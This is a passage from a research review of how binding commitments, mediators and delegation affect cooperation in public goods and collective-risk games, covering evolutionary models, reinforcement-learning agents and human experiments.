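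Han and colleagues also let agreements last for several rounds. If some signatories did not contribute, proposers had to decide whether to continue or to claim the penalty and stop. With r = 3 and ε = 0.25, the most successful proposers could be lenient in agreements of fewer than ten rounds. They needed to insist on as many contributors as they had required signatures only in agreements of more than about 40 rounds.

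### Restricting what outsiders receive

*Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2015) compares two ways for proposers to deal with players who refuse to commit. In the first, proposers play only if all members accept, which is the same as setting F to five in a group of five. In the second, the game always goes ahead, and proposers give up additional payoff to reduce the share of anyone who refused.

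Restricting outsiders' share of the benefit works better than refusing to play if the restriction is effective and its cost is low enough. With five agents, r = 3 and a proposal cost of 0.5, the paper's formula implies that excluding outsiders completely is worth a total cost of up to about 3. Above that, refusing to play is better. But even free restriction helps little if outsiders still receive nearly a full share. Restriction has a bigger advantage in larger groups, where a single refusal stops the game under the unanimity rule and more proposers can share the cost of restriction.

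Restricting outsiders' access turns a public good into an excludable one, like the toll bridge in Tabarrok's analysis of assurance contracts. Restriction therefore does not help with a good such as a stable climate, from which nobody can exclude outsiders.

### A central authority and a stricter threshold

Neither approach stops second-order free-riding. *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2017) replaces the proposers with a central authority that invites everyone to commit. If enough agents accept, they share the arrangement cost equally, so no agent can commit and leave a proposer to cover it. Violators pay a fine, which does not go to the other agents. When r = 3, the fine must be at least 0.40, the amount a violator saves by breaking the commitment.

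With r = 3, ε = 0.5 and four acceptances required, the population with proposers spent 42 per cent of the time with everyone proposing, 13 per cent with unconditional contributors and 45 per cent with nobody contributing. With the central authority, agents that accept and comply made up 97 per cent. These shares imply an average payoff of about 1.06 with proposers and 1.85 with the authority, out of a possible 2.

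The authority must still set a stricter participation threshold than some proposers could. If too few agents accept a proposer's offer, nobody plays, but if too few accept the authority's offer, the agents play the ordinary game without an agreement. An agent can therefore stay outside the agreement, free-riding if it forms and contributing if it fails. Such outsiders cooperate well with each other, so a population of them earns as much as a population of signatories, apart from the fee.

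Which strategy spreads therefore depends on the mixed groups. Signatories contribute when the agreement forms, so they earn 1 less than the outsiders in their group, ignoring the fee. When it fails, the outsiders contribute and the signatories do not, which reverses the difference. If a group of five needs three signatures, the agreement fails with one or two signatories and forms with three or four, so the gains and losses cancel. If it needs four, the agreement fails in three of the four cases, and signatories earn more overall.

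More than half of the members must therefore sign, whatever the value of r. With r = 4, proposers need only three signatures out of five, but the authority needs four. Risk dominance is only an approximate guide here, because in simulations with r = 3 the compliant signatories were already the most common type at three signatures. With only one or two signatures, they did worse than the proposers had.

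Han and colleagues assume that arranging an agreement centrally costs no more than arranging it individually, which favours the authority in the comparison. They leave the costs of police, courts and similar institutions for future work. In the example, those costs would cancel the welfare gain if they reached about 0.8 per agent per game.

### Punishment and reward on a grid

In these models, any agent can meet any other. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) instead places 10,000 agents on a square grid. Each agent plays in five overlapping groups of five and copies strategies only from its neighbours. Cooperators can therefore survive in clusters, where they mostly meet one another. Each of the eight possible strategies combines three choices: whether to commit, whether to contribute if the commitment forms, and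 whether to contribute if it does not.

Flores and Han first simulated commitments without enforcement. At participation thresholds of 1, 2, 4 and 5, agents cooperated about as much as they would have without commitments. Only agents that did not commit survived at low thresholds, and only agents that committed survived at high ones. Agents therefore knew in effect whether the commitment would form, so whether it formed gave them no new information. At a threshold of 3, both kinds of agent coexisted and cooperation rose, because conditional cooperators avoided exploitation by sometimes defecting when they met defectors.

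They then fined agents that committed and did not contribute. At a threshold of 1, fines had no effect because the surviving agents never committed. When r was low, the smallest fines that sustained some cooperation were at the intermediate thresholds of 3 and 4. Cooperation took over the population only when both the threshold and the fine were high. At a threshold of 3, it never took over within the range they tested, because agents that did not commit and contributed only when the commitment failed survived alongside those that committed.

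At a threshold of 5, some cooperation survived even with r = 1.1, where contributing brings very little benefit. It survived through a cycle in which fake committers displaced compliant signatories, and agents that refused to commit, and so avoided the fines, displaced the fake committers. Compliant signatories then displaced the refusers by cooperating within their own clusters.

Rewards for compliance worked about equally well at every threshold. An agent can avoid a fine by not committing, but must commit and contribute to earn a reward. Rewards therefore had a clear advantage over fines at low thresholds, but fines did better at a threshold of 4. With a small reward and a threshold of 2, making the public good more productive (raising r) could reduce cooperation for a while. Once r passed 4, non-committing cooperators could survive, and the population switched to strategies that earned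 no reward.

Flores and Han judge these schemes by how often agents contribute. That measure leaves out the cost of the rewards and the losses from fines, so it does not show which scheme gives the highest welfare.

### When more cooperation gives less welfare

Even in the model with proposers, high cooperation can coincide with low welfare. If every agent proposes and contributes, each earns r − 1 − ε/5, which is a loss of 1 when r = 4 and ε = 20. Han and colleagues found that commitments raised average payoffs when the cost of arranging them was fairly low, but reduced average payoffs when that cost was very high and r was also high.

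Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare two rules in a game where two players can each cooperate, defect or leave. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. If one cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If either player leaves, both get an exit payoff between 0 and 1. Before playing, they can agree to a commitment that costs each of them ε and takes effect only if both accept.

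Without any reward for compliance, the option to leave made agents more willing to commit, but most then left instead of cooperating. Song and Han therefore tested two ways of rewarding committed players. A strict rule rewards them only if they cooperate, while a flexible rule rewards them if they either cooperate or leave, but not if they defect.

The strict rule produced more cooperation, but the flexible rule produced more welfare when the exit payoff was high and the reward was 0.5 or less. Song and Han count each reward as a gain to the player and an equal loss to the institution, so rewards cancel out of the total.

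The payoffs may explain this. If the commitment cost ε is 0.1 and leaving pays 0.9, two committed players get 0.9 each by cooperating and 0.8 each by leaving. A population that alternated between committed cooperation and ordinary defection would have to cooperate about 89 per cent of the time to match the welfare of one that always committed and left. A rule that discourages leaving can therefore reduce welfare unless it reliably gets players to cooperate instead. When Song and Han doubled the commitment cost to 0.2, the strict rule gave higher welfare over a wider range of conditions.

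### Models with only a participation threshold

None of these models has a provision threshold. The four group models use linear games, and the optional game has only two players.

| Model | Acceptances needed | If too few accept | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers, with varying F | 1 to 5 of 5 | No game | Penalty paid to proposers |
| Proposers who avoid or restrict outsiders | All, if they avoid outsiders | No game, or a smaller share for outsiders | Penalty paid to proposers |
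| Central authority | 1 to 5 of 5 | Ordinary game | Fine that no agent receives |
| Grid | 0 to 5 of 5 | Ordinary game | None, a fine or a reward |
| Optional two-player game | Both | Ordinary game, with exit | None or a reward |

When proposers call off the game below F acceptances, the group gets nothing, as it would below a provision threshold. But every contribution above F still adds to the benefit. Following the advice to require more acceptances therefore wastes no contributions here, although it can in a threshold game.

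The same risk-dominance sum applies to the earlier five-agent threshold game, in which three contributions of 3 give everyone 10. Without a pledge, payoffs across the possible groups total 15 for unconditional contributors and 20 for free-riders, so free-riding is favoured. With a free pledge that requires three signatures, the totals are 21 for signers and 20 for refusers, so signing is narrowly favoured. The totals are 14 and 10 with four required signatures, and 7 and 0 with five, so stricter pledges spread more easily in this game too.

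If everyone in the population signs, all five members of every group contribute, so welfare is 35 instead of 41. A population of identical agents with fixed, non-random strategies cannot reach 41. The assumption of rare mutations also leaves out a likely outcome. With the three-signature pledge, a large population could stay near the equilibrium signing rate of 69 per cent for a very long time instead of becoming uniform.

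Luo, Lin and Chen (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, model a game without commitments in which the benefit rises along an S-shaped curve, which approximates a provision threshold. If the threshold is low, the population settles at one level of contribution. If it is high, contributions rise when they start above a certain level and fall when they start below it, much like the tipping point in the five-agent game.

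To determine who contributes, a commitment would have to assign agents different roles. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) includes a simple version in which two players agree on which technology each will adopt and one compensates the other. In a threshold game, agents that don't contribute could similarly pay those that do.

### Agents that reason or learn

The researcher decides which strategies exist in these simulations. Han and colleagues left out agents that propose a commitment and then break it, because such agents would lose money and die out. A reasoning agent could invent a strategy that nobody included, such as committing early not to contribute so that the others become pivotal, or writing a new contract after the first one fails. A commitment that resists the free-riders in a simulation may therefore not resist one that uses a new strategy.

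Reinforcement learners are closer to the simulated agents, since both shift towards whatever has earned more. Han and colleagues compare β to the setting that controls how much a reinforcement learner explores. But a learner starts from its own experience and may have to discover how to propose, sign and comply before it benefits from any of them. A simulated mutant receives the complete strategy at once, so it avoids the trouble Heitzig's learners had finding good conditional offers.

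A language-model agent does not normally change its strategy because another agent earned more. Successful strategies could still spread if the people who deploy such agents replace poor earners with better ones, and researchers have begun to study selection among real language models. The simulations are more informative about which commitments would survive such replacement than about what a particular group of agents would agree to when they first meet.

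## Reinforcement-learning agents that can bind themselves

Reinforcement learners have to discover whether contributing pays while the other agents in their group are still learning too.

### Learning when a lone contribution is wasted

Meylahn (2025), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game on Networks*, simulated learners without any commitment device. The group gets the good only if every member contributes, which is the strictest possible threshold. An agent that keeps its money always gets 1, while one that contributes gets a reward if everyone else does too, and otherwise nothing. Each agent's reward is drawn at random before each game. In the simulations it is never below 1 and is above 16 half the time, so full contribution is usually far better for everyone.

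Nobody can free-ride in this game, because the group gets the good only if everyone contributes. The only obstacle to cooperation is the risk of contributing and getting nothing because someone else refused.

Each agent keeps an estimate x of the probability that another agent will contribute. After every game, it moves this estimate 30 per cent of the way towards the share of the others who contributed. In a group of k agents, it contributes if

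x^(k−1) × reward ≥ 1

because all k − 1 others must contribute before it gets the reward. Meylahn placed 50 agents on a circle, where they played in groups of neighbours, and ran each group size 500 times.

| Group size | Chance that all others contribute, if x = 0.5 | Chance that an agent contributes, if x = 0.5 | Runs that ended with everyone contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 100% |
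| 5 | 0.063 | 0.50 | 50.8% |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.35 | 0% |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0% |

When agents in groups of three expect the others to contribute half the time, they contribute more often than that, so everyone's estimate rises. In groups of seven, they contribute less often than the others expect, so the estimates fall until nobody contributes. Groups of five are exactly on the dividing line between these outcomes, and chance decides which one occurs. A different distribution of rewards would move the line, but Meylahn expects larger groups to do worse in any case.

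Meylahn also proves that on any connected network, all agents end up either always contributing or never contributing, though this can take a very long time. On random networks with few links, 48 per cent of runs reached full contribution and the rest had not settled after ten million rounds. On the most densely linked networks, 99.4 per cent of runs ended with no contributions. In the unsettled runs, agents with few neighbours trusted each other and agents with many did not.

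These agents form beliefs about each other and respond to them, but many reinforcement learners track only which of their own actions earned more, so they treat a near miss as no better than a total failure. Suppose the earlier example with five agents needed all five contributions instead of three. If the others each contribute with probability p, contributing changes an agent's expected payoff by 10p⁴ − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.74. Learners that begin by choosing at random contribute half the time, so each loses about 2.4 on average by contributing and learns to stop. Each agent that stops makes contributing less rewarding for the others. With a threshold of three, learners that start the same way would be above the tipping point of 0.34 and would drift towards contributing more.

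Training can also erode language models' contributions. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on collective rewards. In a public goods game, the smaller model's contributions peaked at training step 100, collapsed at step 150 and had only partly recovered by step 200. When the game included a punishment stage, they stayed near the maximum throughout.

In Meylahn's game, a pledge that took effect only if everyone signed would remove the fear completely, because an agent that signed could never end up with less than 1.

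### The Markov commitment game

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, give learners a device of this kind. In their Markov commitment game, each round has three stages:

1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and either accepts or refuses the plan as a whole.
3. If all agents accept, each must carry out its own proposal. If any agent refuses, they all choose their actions freely.

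The commitment is binding, voluntary and conditional, and its participation threshold is always the whole group. The agents see each other's proposed actions but not the strategies or code behind them. Unlike the players in the commitment folk theorem, they don't have to submit identical plans.

An agent can accept a plan without promising to contribute. In the five-agent threshold game, three agents could propose to contribute and two could propose to keep their money. If they expect nobody to contribute after a refusal, all five should accept, because the contributors get 7 instead of 0 and the others get 10. This plan reaches the full welfare of 41, compared with 35 for the five-signature pledge.

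The agents still have to work out who proposes what. If five identical agents propose at random and have only one attempt, they will accept any plan with at least three contributors and refuse the rest. This is the same problem as the three-signature pledge and has the same success rate, 0.83. Learners that play repeatedly may do better by settling into different roles.

Zhu and colleagues prove that in the prisoner's dilemma with this device, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium and no other outcome is better for both players. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so learners could still end up defecting.

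### Differentiable commitment learning

Zhu and colleagues call their training method differentiable commitment learning. Each agent learns three policies, one for proposing, one for accepting or refusing, and one for acting when there is no agreement. A policy gives the probability of each choice in each situation. The agent also learns to estimate Q, its expected future payoff after a given combination of actions. Its expected payoff is the average of

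- Q(proposed actions), if everyone accepts
- Q(freely chosen actions), if anyone refuses.

The agent improves each policy by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change would raise this average most. It updates the action policy only from rounds in which somebody refused, because that policy has no effect when everyone accepts. The gradient for the proposal policy has to include the effect that a different proposal may have on whether the others accept.

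Zhu and colleagues' payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma illustrate this. Two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors −2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Suppose the partner proposes to cooperate, and accepts mutual cooperation 90 per cent of the time but being the only cooperator just 10 per cent of the time. If there is no agreement, both players defect. An agent willing to accept either plan expects −1.1 from proposing to cooperate and −1.8 from proposing to defect. If it wrongly assumed that the partner would accept any plan half the time, it would expect −1.5 and −1, and would propose to defect.

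Differentiable commitment learning calculates how a change in an agent's proposal would change each other agent's probability of accepting it, and includes this effect in the gradient, so the agent doesn't have to discover it by trial and error from refused proposals. A yes-or-no choice is not differentiable, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation during training.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes in general terms between a naive gradient, which leaves out the other agent's response, and a total derivative, which includes it. An earlier method, learning with opponent-learning awareness, takes into account the other agent's next learning step. Zhu and colleagues' method requires only the other agents' current rules for accepting. Each agent has direct access to those rules in the centralized version but has to estimate them in the decentralized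 version.

To steer learners away from mutual defection, Zhu and colleagues add an incentive-compatibility constraint on the proposals. For every agent i,

average Qᵢ(proposed actions) ≥ average Qᵢ(freely chosen actions)

The group's proposed plans should, on average, leave no agent worse off than it would be without an agreement. If they do leave an agent worse off, training adds a penalty proportional to that agent's loss, and all agents adjust their proposals to reduce the penalty.

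Zhu and colleagues argue that this does not sacrifice an agent's own interests, because each agent can still refuse any plan. But the penalty makes an agent's proposals respond to other agents' losses, which a purely selfish agent would ignore. Someone deploying an agent for private gain would therefore have a reason to train it without the penalty.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with four others in the prisoner's dilemma, averaging over ten runs of each.

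| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Differentiable commitment learning | Mutual cooperation, total payoff −2 |
| Mediator that maximizes total payoff | Second best |
| Mediator that must also satisfy constraints | Settled on neither cooperation nor defection |
| Contracts that transfer rewards between agents | Mutual defection |
| Independent learners without a device | Mutual defection |

The decentralized version also reached mutual cooperation, but fluctuated more before it did. The trained agents almost always proposed and accepted cooperation. They defected whenever there was no agreement, so the device was responsible for the cooperation.

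The comparison is less informative about the rival methods. Zhu and colleagues attribute the contract method's failure to its lack of hand-crafted rules or a specially chosen set of contracts. They suspect the constrained mediator failed because it estimated payoffs inaccurately while its objective kept changing.

The trained agents also protect themselves well. If the other player always proposes a plan in which it defects and they cooperate, they refuse and defect. In a larger group, however, this protection does not preserve cooperation, because one agent that refuses every plan leaves all the others without an agreement.

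### Free-riders inside an accepted plan

Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents in a linear public goods game with no provision threshold. Each contribution costs 1 and adds 1.5 (the benefit factor) to a pool that the agents share equally. (The printed payoff formula omits the division by the number of agents, but the reported results fit only with that division.) They tested only the method with the incentive-compatibility constraint in this game.

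Groups of every size accepted more than 99 per cent of plans. Each contribution raises total welfare by 0.5, so dividing the reported welfare by 0.5 gives the average number of contributors under those plans.

| Agents | Reported welfare | Welfare if all contribute | Average number of contributors | Fewest contributors who would all gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.997 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
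| 5 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.659 | 5 | 7.3 | 7 |

The larger groups accepted plans in which some agents contributed nothing. With four contributors out of five, each contributor gains 0.2 and the free-rider gains 1.2. All five do better than they would without an agreement, so they all accept, and the constraint doesn't prevent the free-riding. If a second agent proposed to keep its money, the remaining three contributors would each lose 0.1 and should refuse. The groups therefore ended up with close to the smallest number of contributors that the contributors would accept.

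The group of five lost about 20 per cent of the available welfare this way, and the group of ten about 27 per cent. An agreement rate of 99 per cent is compatible with a good deal of free-riding, because the free-riders now sign a plan that requires no contribution from them instead of refusing to sign.

The same behaviour could be an advantage in a threshold game. If learners reduced their contributions until every contributor was pivotal, five agents with a threshold of three would stop at exactly three contributors, the best outcome. The five-agent results are encouraging because welfare hardly varied between runs, which suggests that the agents had settled into fixed roles. But Zhu and colleagues did not test a game with a provision threshold, where a plan with one contributor too few produces nothing.

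Unanimity is also harder to reach in larger groups. Assuming refusals are independent, a group of ten that accepts 99.1 per cent of plans needs each member to accept about 99.9 per cent of them. If each member refused by mistake 5 per cent of the time, the group would agree on only 60 per cent of plans. Training also took longer with more agents, at 4 hours for two and 32 for ten, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of agents.

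### Mediators that learn how much to offer

A mediator can keep some cooperation going when an agent refuses to commit. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside agents, which commit by letting it choose their actions. The mediator can act differently depending on who has committed, so it learns how many agents must commit before it contributes on their behalf instead of following a fixed participation threshold. *CoopEval* (2026) has language-model agents design such mediators.

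Ivanov and colleagues compare two kinds of mediator. One, the naive mediator, maximizes the total payoff of the agents that have committed. This is enough to produce cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where the mediator learned to cooperate only when both agents committed, and both did so about 96 per cent of the time.

With three agents, the naive mediator allows free-riding. In the linear game that Ivanov and colleagues use, each contribution costs an agent 1 and adds 2 to a pool shared equally by all three. If two agents commit, the naive mediator contributes for both, because each of them gains 1/3. The third agent gets 4/3 without contributing and would get only 1 by committing, so it stays out. The other two stay committed, because if one left, the mediator would stop contributing and both would get 0. The learners settled into this stable outcome, committing 66 per cent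 of the time and earning 0.65 on a scale where full contribution earns 1.

The constrained mediator must also satisfy two conditions on average. An agent that commits must do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent that stays out must do no better than it would by committing. During training, the mediator gives a condition more weight while the agents' payoffs violate it.

In the three-agent game, the solution is for the mediator to contribute on behalf of two committed agents only 75 per cent of the time. The third agent then expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 by staying out, the same as it would get by committing. The trained mediator's probability was very close, at 0.77. In a similar example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a leader's best commitment is a random mixture that leaves the follower indifferent, and a leader who cannot randomize gains nothing from committing.

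| Agents | Reward without a mediator | Naive: commitment rate | Naive: reward | Constrained: commitment rate | Constrained: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 66% | 0.652 | 92% | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0 | 16% | 0.005 | 96% | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0 | 12% | 0.014 | 93% | 0.817 |

The naive mediator almost completely failed in the two larger groups, even though cooperation was possible. In both, a contribution returned 0.2 to each agent, so contributors gained only if at least six agents contributed. Exactly six committed agents would be a stable outcome, but an agent gains only 0.2 by being the sixth to commit and loses 0.8 by committing when six others already have. Although the game is linear, the mediator's offer creates something like a provision threshold, and the learners failed to coordinate on it.

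The constrained mediator makes refusal less profitable without cancelling the agreement. If one of the three agents refuses, the expected total payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, whereas in the Markov commitment game it would fall to 0. An occasional mistake therefore does less damage under the mediator, but this approach needs a trusted third party that controls the actions of everyone who commits.

### Committing for one turn or for ten

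Ivanov and colleagues then extended the game to ten turns. Each agent started with 1 unit and chose each turn whether to contribute half of what it had. Payoffs carried over to the next turn, so the gains from cooperation compounded. In one version, agents decided every turn whether to commit. In the other, they decided once for all ten turns.

| Three agents | Commitment rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
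| Naive mediator, one turn | 67% | 0.145 |
| Constrained mediator, one turn | 80% | 0.478 |
| Naive mediator, ten turns | 99% | 0.963 |
| Constrained mediator, ten turns | 99.5% | 0.986 |

With one-turn commitments and a naive mediator, two agents again committed while the third exploited them. The constrained mediator only partly solved this. Ivanov and colleagues suggest this may be because it weights the conditions in a simplified way, or because one-turn commitments are too limited. With ten-turn commitments, even the naive mediator came close to the best outcome.

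The payoffs suggest why. If all three agents contribute in a turn, each agent's holdings grow by half. If one stays out while the other two contribute, its holdings grow by two-thirds, provided all three started the turn with equal amounts. But the other two agents' holdings then grow by only a sixth, so they have less to contribute later. An agent that stays out for all ten turns ends with about 16 units, compared with 58 if everyone commits. An agent that has to choose once for the whole game therefore has no reason to free-ride.

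This advantage depends on compounding. In a repeated version of the five-agent threshold game without compounding, an agent that expected three others to contribute every round would save 3 per round by staying out. A longer commitment would increase both this saving and the agent's loss if the others stopped contributing.

Longer commitments were also not enough in larger groups. With ten agents, even the constrained mediator could not secure full commitment for the whole game. Agents committed about 90 per cent of the time and earned 0.73, compared with 8 per cent and nothing under the naive mediator. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the partial failure to the game's greater complexity. They did not compare their mediators with other methods because they chose simple games whose best outcome they already knew.

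### Learning who should pay

Neither method was tested on a threshold game in which only some agents need to contribute, but Ivanov and colleagues tested a game with unequal roles. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2. The second player can also sacrifice its payoff, so that it gets 0 and the first player gets 5. When both players committed, a naive mediator always chose the sacrifice because 5 is the highest total. The second player therefore did not commit, and both players defected.

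The constrained mediator learned to choose mutual cooperation about 60 per cent of the time and the sacrifice otherwise. This gave the second player an expected payoff of about 1.2, slightly more than it would get by refusing, and both players committed at least 98 per cent of the time. Their total payoff was about 4.35, close to 4.5, the highest total the second player would accept.

The same approach could work in the five-agent threshold game. If all five agents commit, the mediator could pick three contributors at random, which gives each agent an expected payoff of 8.2. If one agent refuses, the mediator could have three of the other four contribute 82 per cent of the time. The agent that refused would also expect 8.2, so it would gain nothing by refusing. Total welfare would be 41 if everyone commits and about 34 if one agent refuses.

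To ensure that exactly three of five agents contribute, a mediator would need to choose the contributors jointly. In their public goods games, Ivanov and colleagues used a simpler mediator that chose each agent's action separately. If it made each of the five contribute with probability 0.6, exactly three would contribute only 35 per cent of the time. It could assign the same three agents every time, but then the other two would always benefit without contributing. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a mediator that estimates each agent's return separately and takes past rewards into account. In a repeated threshold game, a record of past rewards could help a mediator spread contributions among the agents over time.

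Agents can also take turns without a mediator if their commitments cover several rounds. Zhu and colleagues tested a game in which one player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. No plan for a single round benefits both players, so agents that could commit only one round ahead would have nothing to agree on. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns giving, and each gained a net 1 every two rounds.

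Without a binding commitment, taking turns or drawing lots depends on the chosen agents' willingness to contribute. *Avalon-M1* includes a survival game in which enough members of a crew must leave before the air runs out. The agents could hold their own lottery, but those picked could refuse to go. The agents picked complied 61 per cent of the time early in training, 77 per cent at the peak and 68 per cent at step 200. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190, but too few did in 2 of the 30 runs at step 200. In those two runs, most of the agents picked refused to leave, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard.

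## Experiments with people and with people who delegate to artificial agents

Reinforcement learners need thousands of games to learn the value of contributing. People read the rules once, play for money, and start with expectations about how others will behave.

### How often people reach the target

In the original collective-risk experiment by Milinski and colleagues, groups of six had to give up half of their 240 euros to be sure of keeping the rest. Half of the groups reached this target when failure carried a 90 per cent risk of losing everything, but none did when the risk was 10 per cent.

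Only the failures at a 90 per cent risk of loss are puzzling, because at 10 per cent a group that reaches the target is worse off on average than one that contributes nothing. At 90 per cent, a group that narrowly misses the target by stopping at 118 has 122 left and expects to keep about 12, half of what it would expect if nobody had contributed.

Success rates vary a good deal between experiments with the same rules. The baseline in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) is 12 groups of people who had played the 90 per cent version in an earlier experiment. Eight of those groups succeeded, which is two thirds rather than half.

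*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a collective-risk experiment in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Messages kept cooperative players contributing for longer when their group fell behind, but did not change the behavior of the real free-riders. These non-binding messages therefore reduced the fear of contributing in vain but not the temptation to free-ride.

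### Pledges that bind one player or the whole group

Chen and Komorita (1994), in *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma*, tested pledges of different strength in two experiments. Players in the pledge conditions announced a contribution before making their actual decision, while players in a control condition decided without pledging. Pledges increased cooperation, but the size of the increase depended on how strongly the pledge committed the players.

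*Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) gives figures for two of the conditions. Pledges and contributions reached up to 73 per cent of what players had when a pledge bound everyone in the group to the same amount, but came to 36 per cent when it bound only the player who made it.

Kurzban and colleagues' game shows why the difference is so large. It is linear, has five players and returns a third of each token to every player. If a pledge binds only the person who makes it, and that person gives a token alone, they lose two thirds of it while the other four players each gain a third. If a pledge makes all five give a token, each gets back one and two thirds, so everyone gains.

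The stronger pledge was not voluntary in the sense used here, because it also bound people who had not made it. The weaker one was voluntary and binding, but unconditional. Kurzban and colleagues don't mention a provision threshold in describing the experiment, and a threshold could change the result in either direction. A lone pledge does more good if it brings the target within reach of the others, but the person who made it can also lose the whole amount if the group misses the target.

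Kurzban and colleagues tested a way for players to commit a little at a time. In each of ten rounds, five players had 90 seconds to move up to 50 tokens into a group account while they watched each other's contributions change on the screen. Half of the ten groups could take tokens back, so their contributions were not binding until time ran out. In the other half, each token was committed as soon as a player contributed it. Contributions fell over the ten rounds in the groups that could take tokens back and stayed fairly stable in the others. The average over all rounds did not differ significantly, which is not surprising with five groups in each condition. In a second experiment, most players were willing to match the lowest contributor in their group or give slightly more.

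Players in the collective-risk game already contribute in small, visible and final payments, yet half of Milinski's groups failed to reach the target at 90 per cent risk. Small steps limit what a player can lose to free-riders in a linear game, where every token still earns something, but in a threshold game all the steps are wasted if the group stops short. A refund bonus, which Tabarrok says has worked in his laboratory experiments, would insure players against that loss.

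Commitment can also reduce cooperation. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports an experiment in which strangers made public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated less when they could publicly commit to their actions. This may be because cooperation in repeated games often depends on the threat of retaliating against defection, and a player who has committed to an action gives up that threat.

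### Why choosing a delegate is a commitment

A person who picks a program to play all ten rounds, and cannot replace it, has made a binding commitment to a strategy. The strategy may well be conditional, such as giving 2 for as long as the others keep giving. The commitment takes effect regardless of how many other people commit.

Players choose their programs without seeing anyone else's, so a program cannot encourage others to contribute the way a public pledge might. It only prevents the person who chose it from reacting during the game. For example, they can no longer stop contributing in anger after seeing in round three that two others have given nothing.

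Delegation changes little in the theory of the game. Huynh and colleagues' list of stable totals already assumes that each player picks a complete plan, and delegation prevents players from abandoning it. Contribution totals of zero and of exactly the target are still stable. If delegation helps more groups reach the target, the reason must be how people choose when they have to make all their decisions at once.

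### Ready-made delegates

Domingos and colleagues tested this in the original game at 90 per cent risk. In 15 groups of six, each participant chose one of five programs.

| Program | What it does each round |
|---|---|
| Always-0 | Gives nothing |
| Always-2 | Gives 2 |
| Always-4 | Gives 4 |
| Compensator | Gives only if the other five gave 10 or less in total in the previous round |
| Reciprocal | Gives only if the other five gave 10 or more in total in the previous round |

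All the programs stop contributing once the pool reaches the target. The figure of 10 is the total when five players give 2 each, and six players who keep to 2 reach exactly 120. Participants saw the programs labelled with letters instead of these names, made their choice, and then watched.

Thirteen of the 15 groups reached the target. The most popular programs were always-2 and the compensator. Fewer people chose always-0, and more chose always-4 or the reciprocal program, than a model of the earlier human games predicted. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to give their group the best chance of success.

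The short menu of delegates could explain this result, so Domingos and colleagues had another eight groups program their own. Each participant set a first contribution, a trigger level for the total the others gave in the previous round, and how much to give when that total was above, equal to or below the trigger. These settings allow more than 800 different programs. Seven of the eight groups succeeded.

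These samples are small. Across both kinds of delegate, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups without delegates. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five. Domingos and colleagues report no significance test, and their comparison groups came from a different experiment.

Participants also could not choose whether to delegate. When Domingos and colleagues asked what they would do another time, most said they would rather play the game themselves, although more of those who had programmed their own delegate were willing to delegate again. If this commitment were voluntary, therefore, few people might make it.

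The improvement disappeared when people played alongside programs instead of delegating to them. In each of 16 mixed groups, three people played with three programs taken from successful groups in the programming experiment. Judging by the survey counts, 11 of the 16 groups succeeded, about the same share as among people alone. In the groups that failed, 80 per cent of the people thought that the humans had contributed more than the programs, but the programs had contributed very slightly more.

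### Delegates that people could reprogram

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran a larger online experiment with 115 groups of four. They compared groups with and without delegates, and gave players either three choices per round (0, 2 or 4) or five (0 to 4). After the game, they announced a surprise second game with the same group. Before it started, people who had delegated could see each other's programs and change their own.

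The new delegates could do more than the old ones. Each had a starting move, a table of responses to the others' average contribution in the previous round, and a second table that replaced the first when the pool reached a level the participant had set. Only 16 of 284 people programmed a delegate that always gave a fixed amount under each table and never changed between them.

| | Earlier experiment | Later experiment, first game |
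|---|---|---|
| Players per group | 6 | 4 |
| Target | 120 of 240 | 80 of 160 |
| Risk of losing everything after failure | 90% | 50% |
| Choices per round | 3 | 3 or 5 |
| Success without delegates | 8 of 12 groups | 37 of 44 groups |
| Success with delegates | 20 of 23 groups | 42 of 71 groups |

With three choices, groups with delegates contributed significantly more in both games but were no more successful at reaching the target. With five choices, they contributed about the same as groups without delegates, but only about half reached the target, compared with 91 per cent of groups without delegates.

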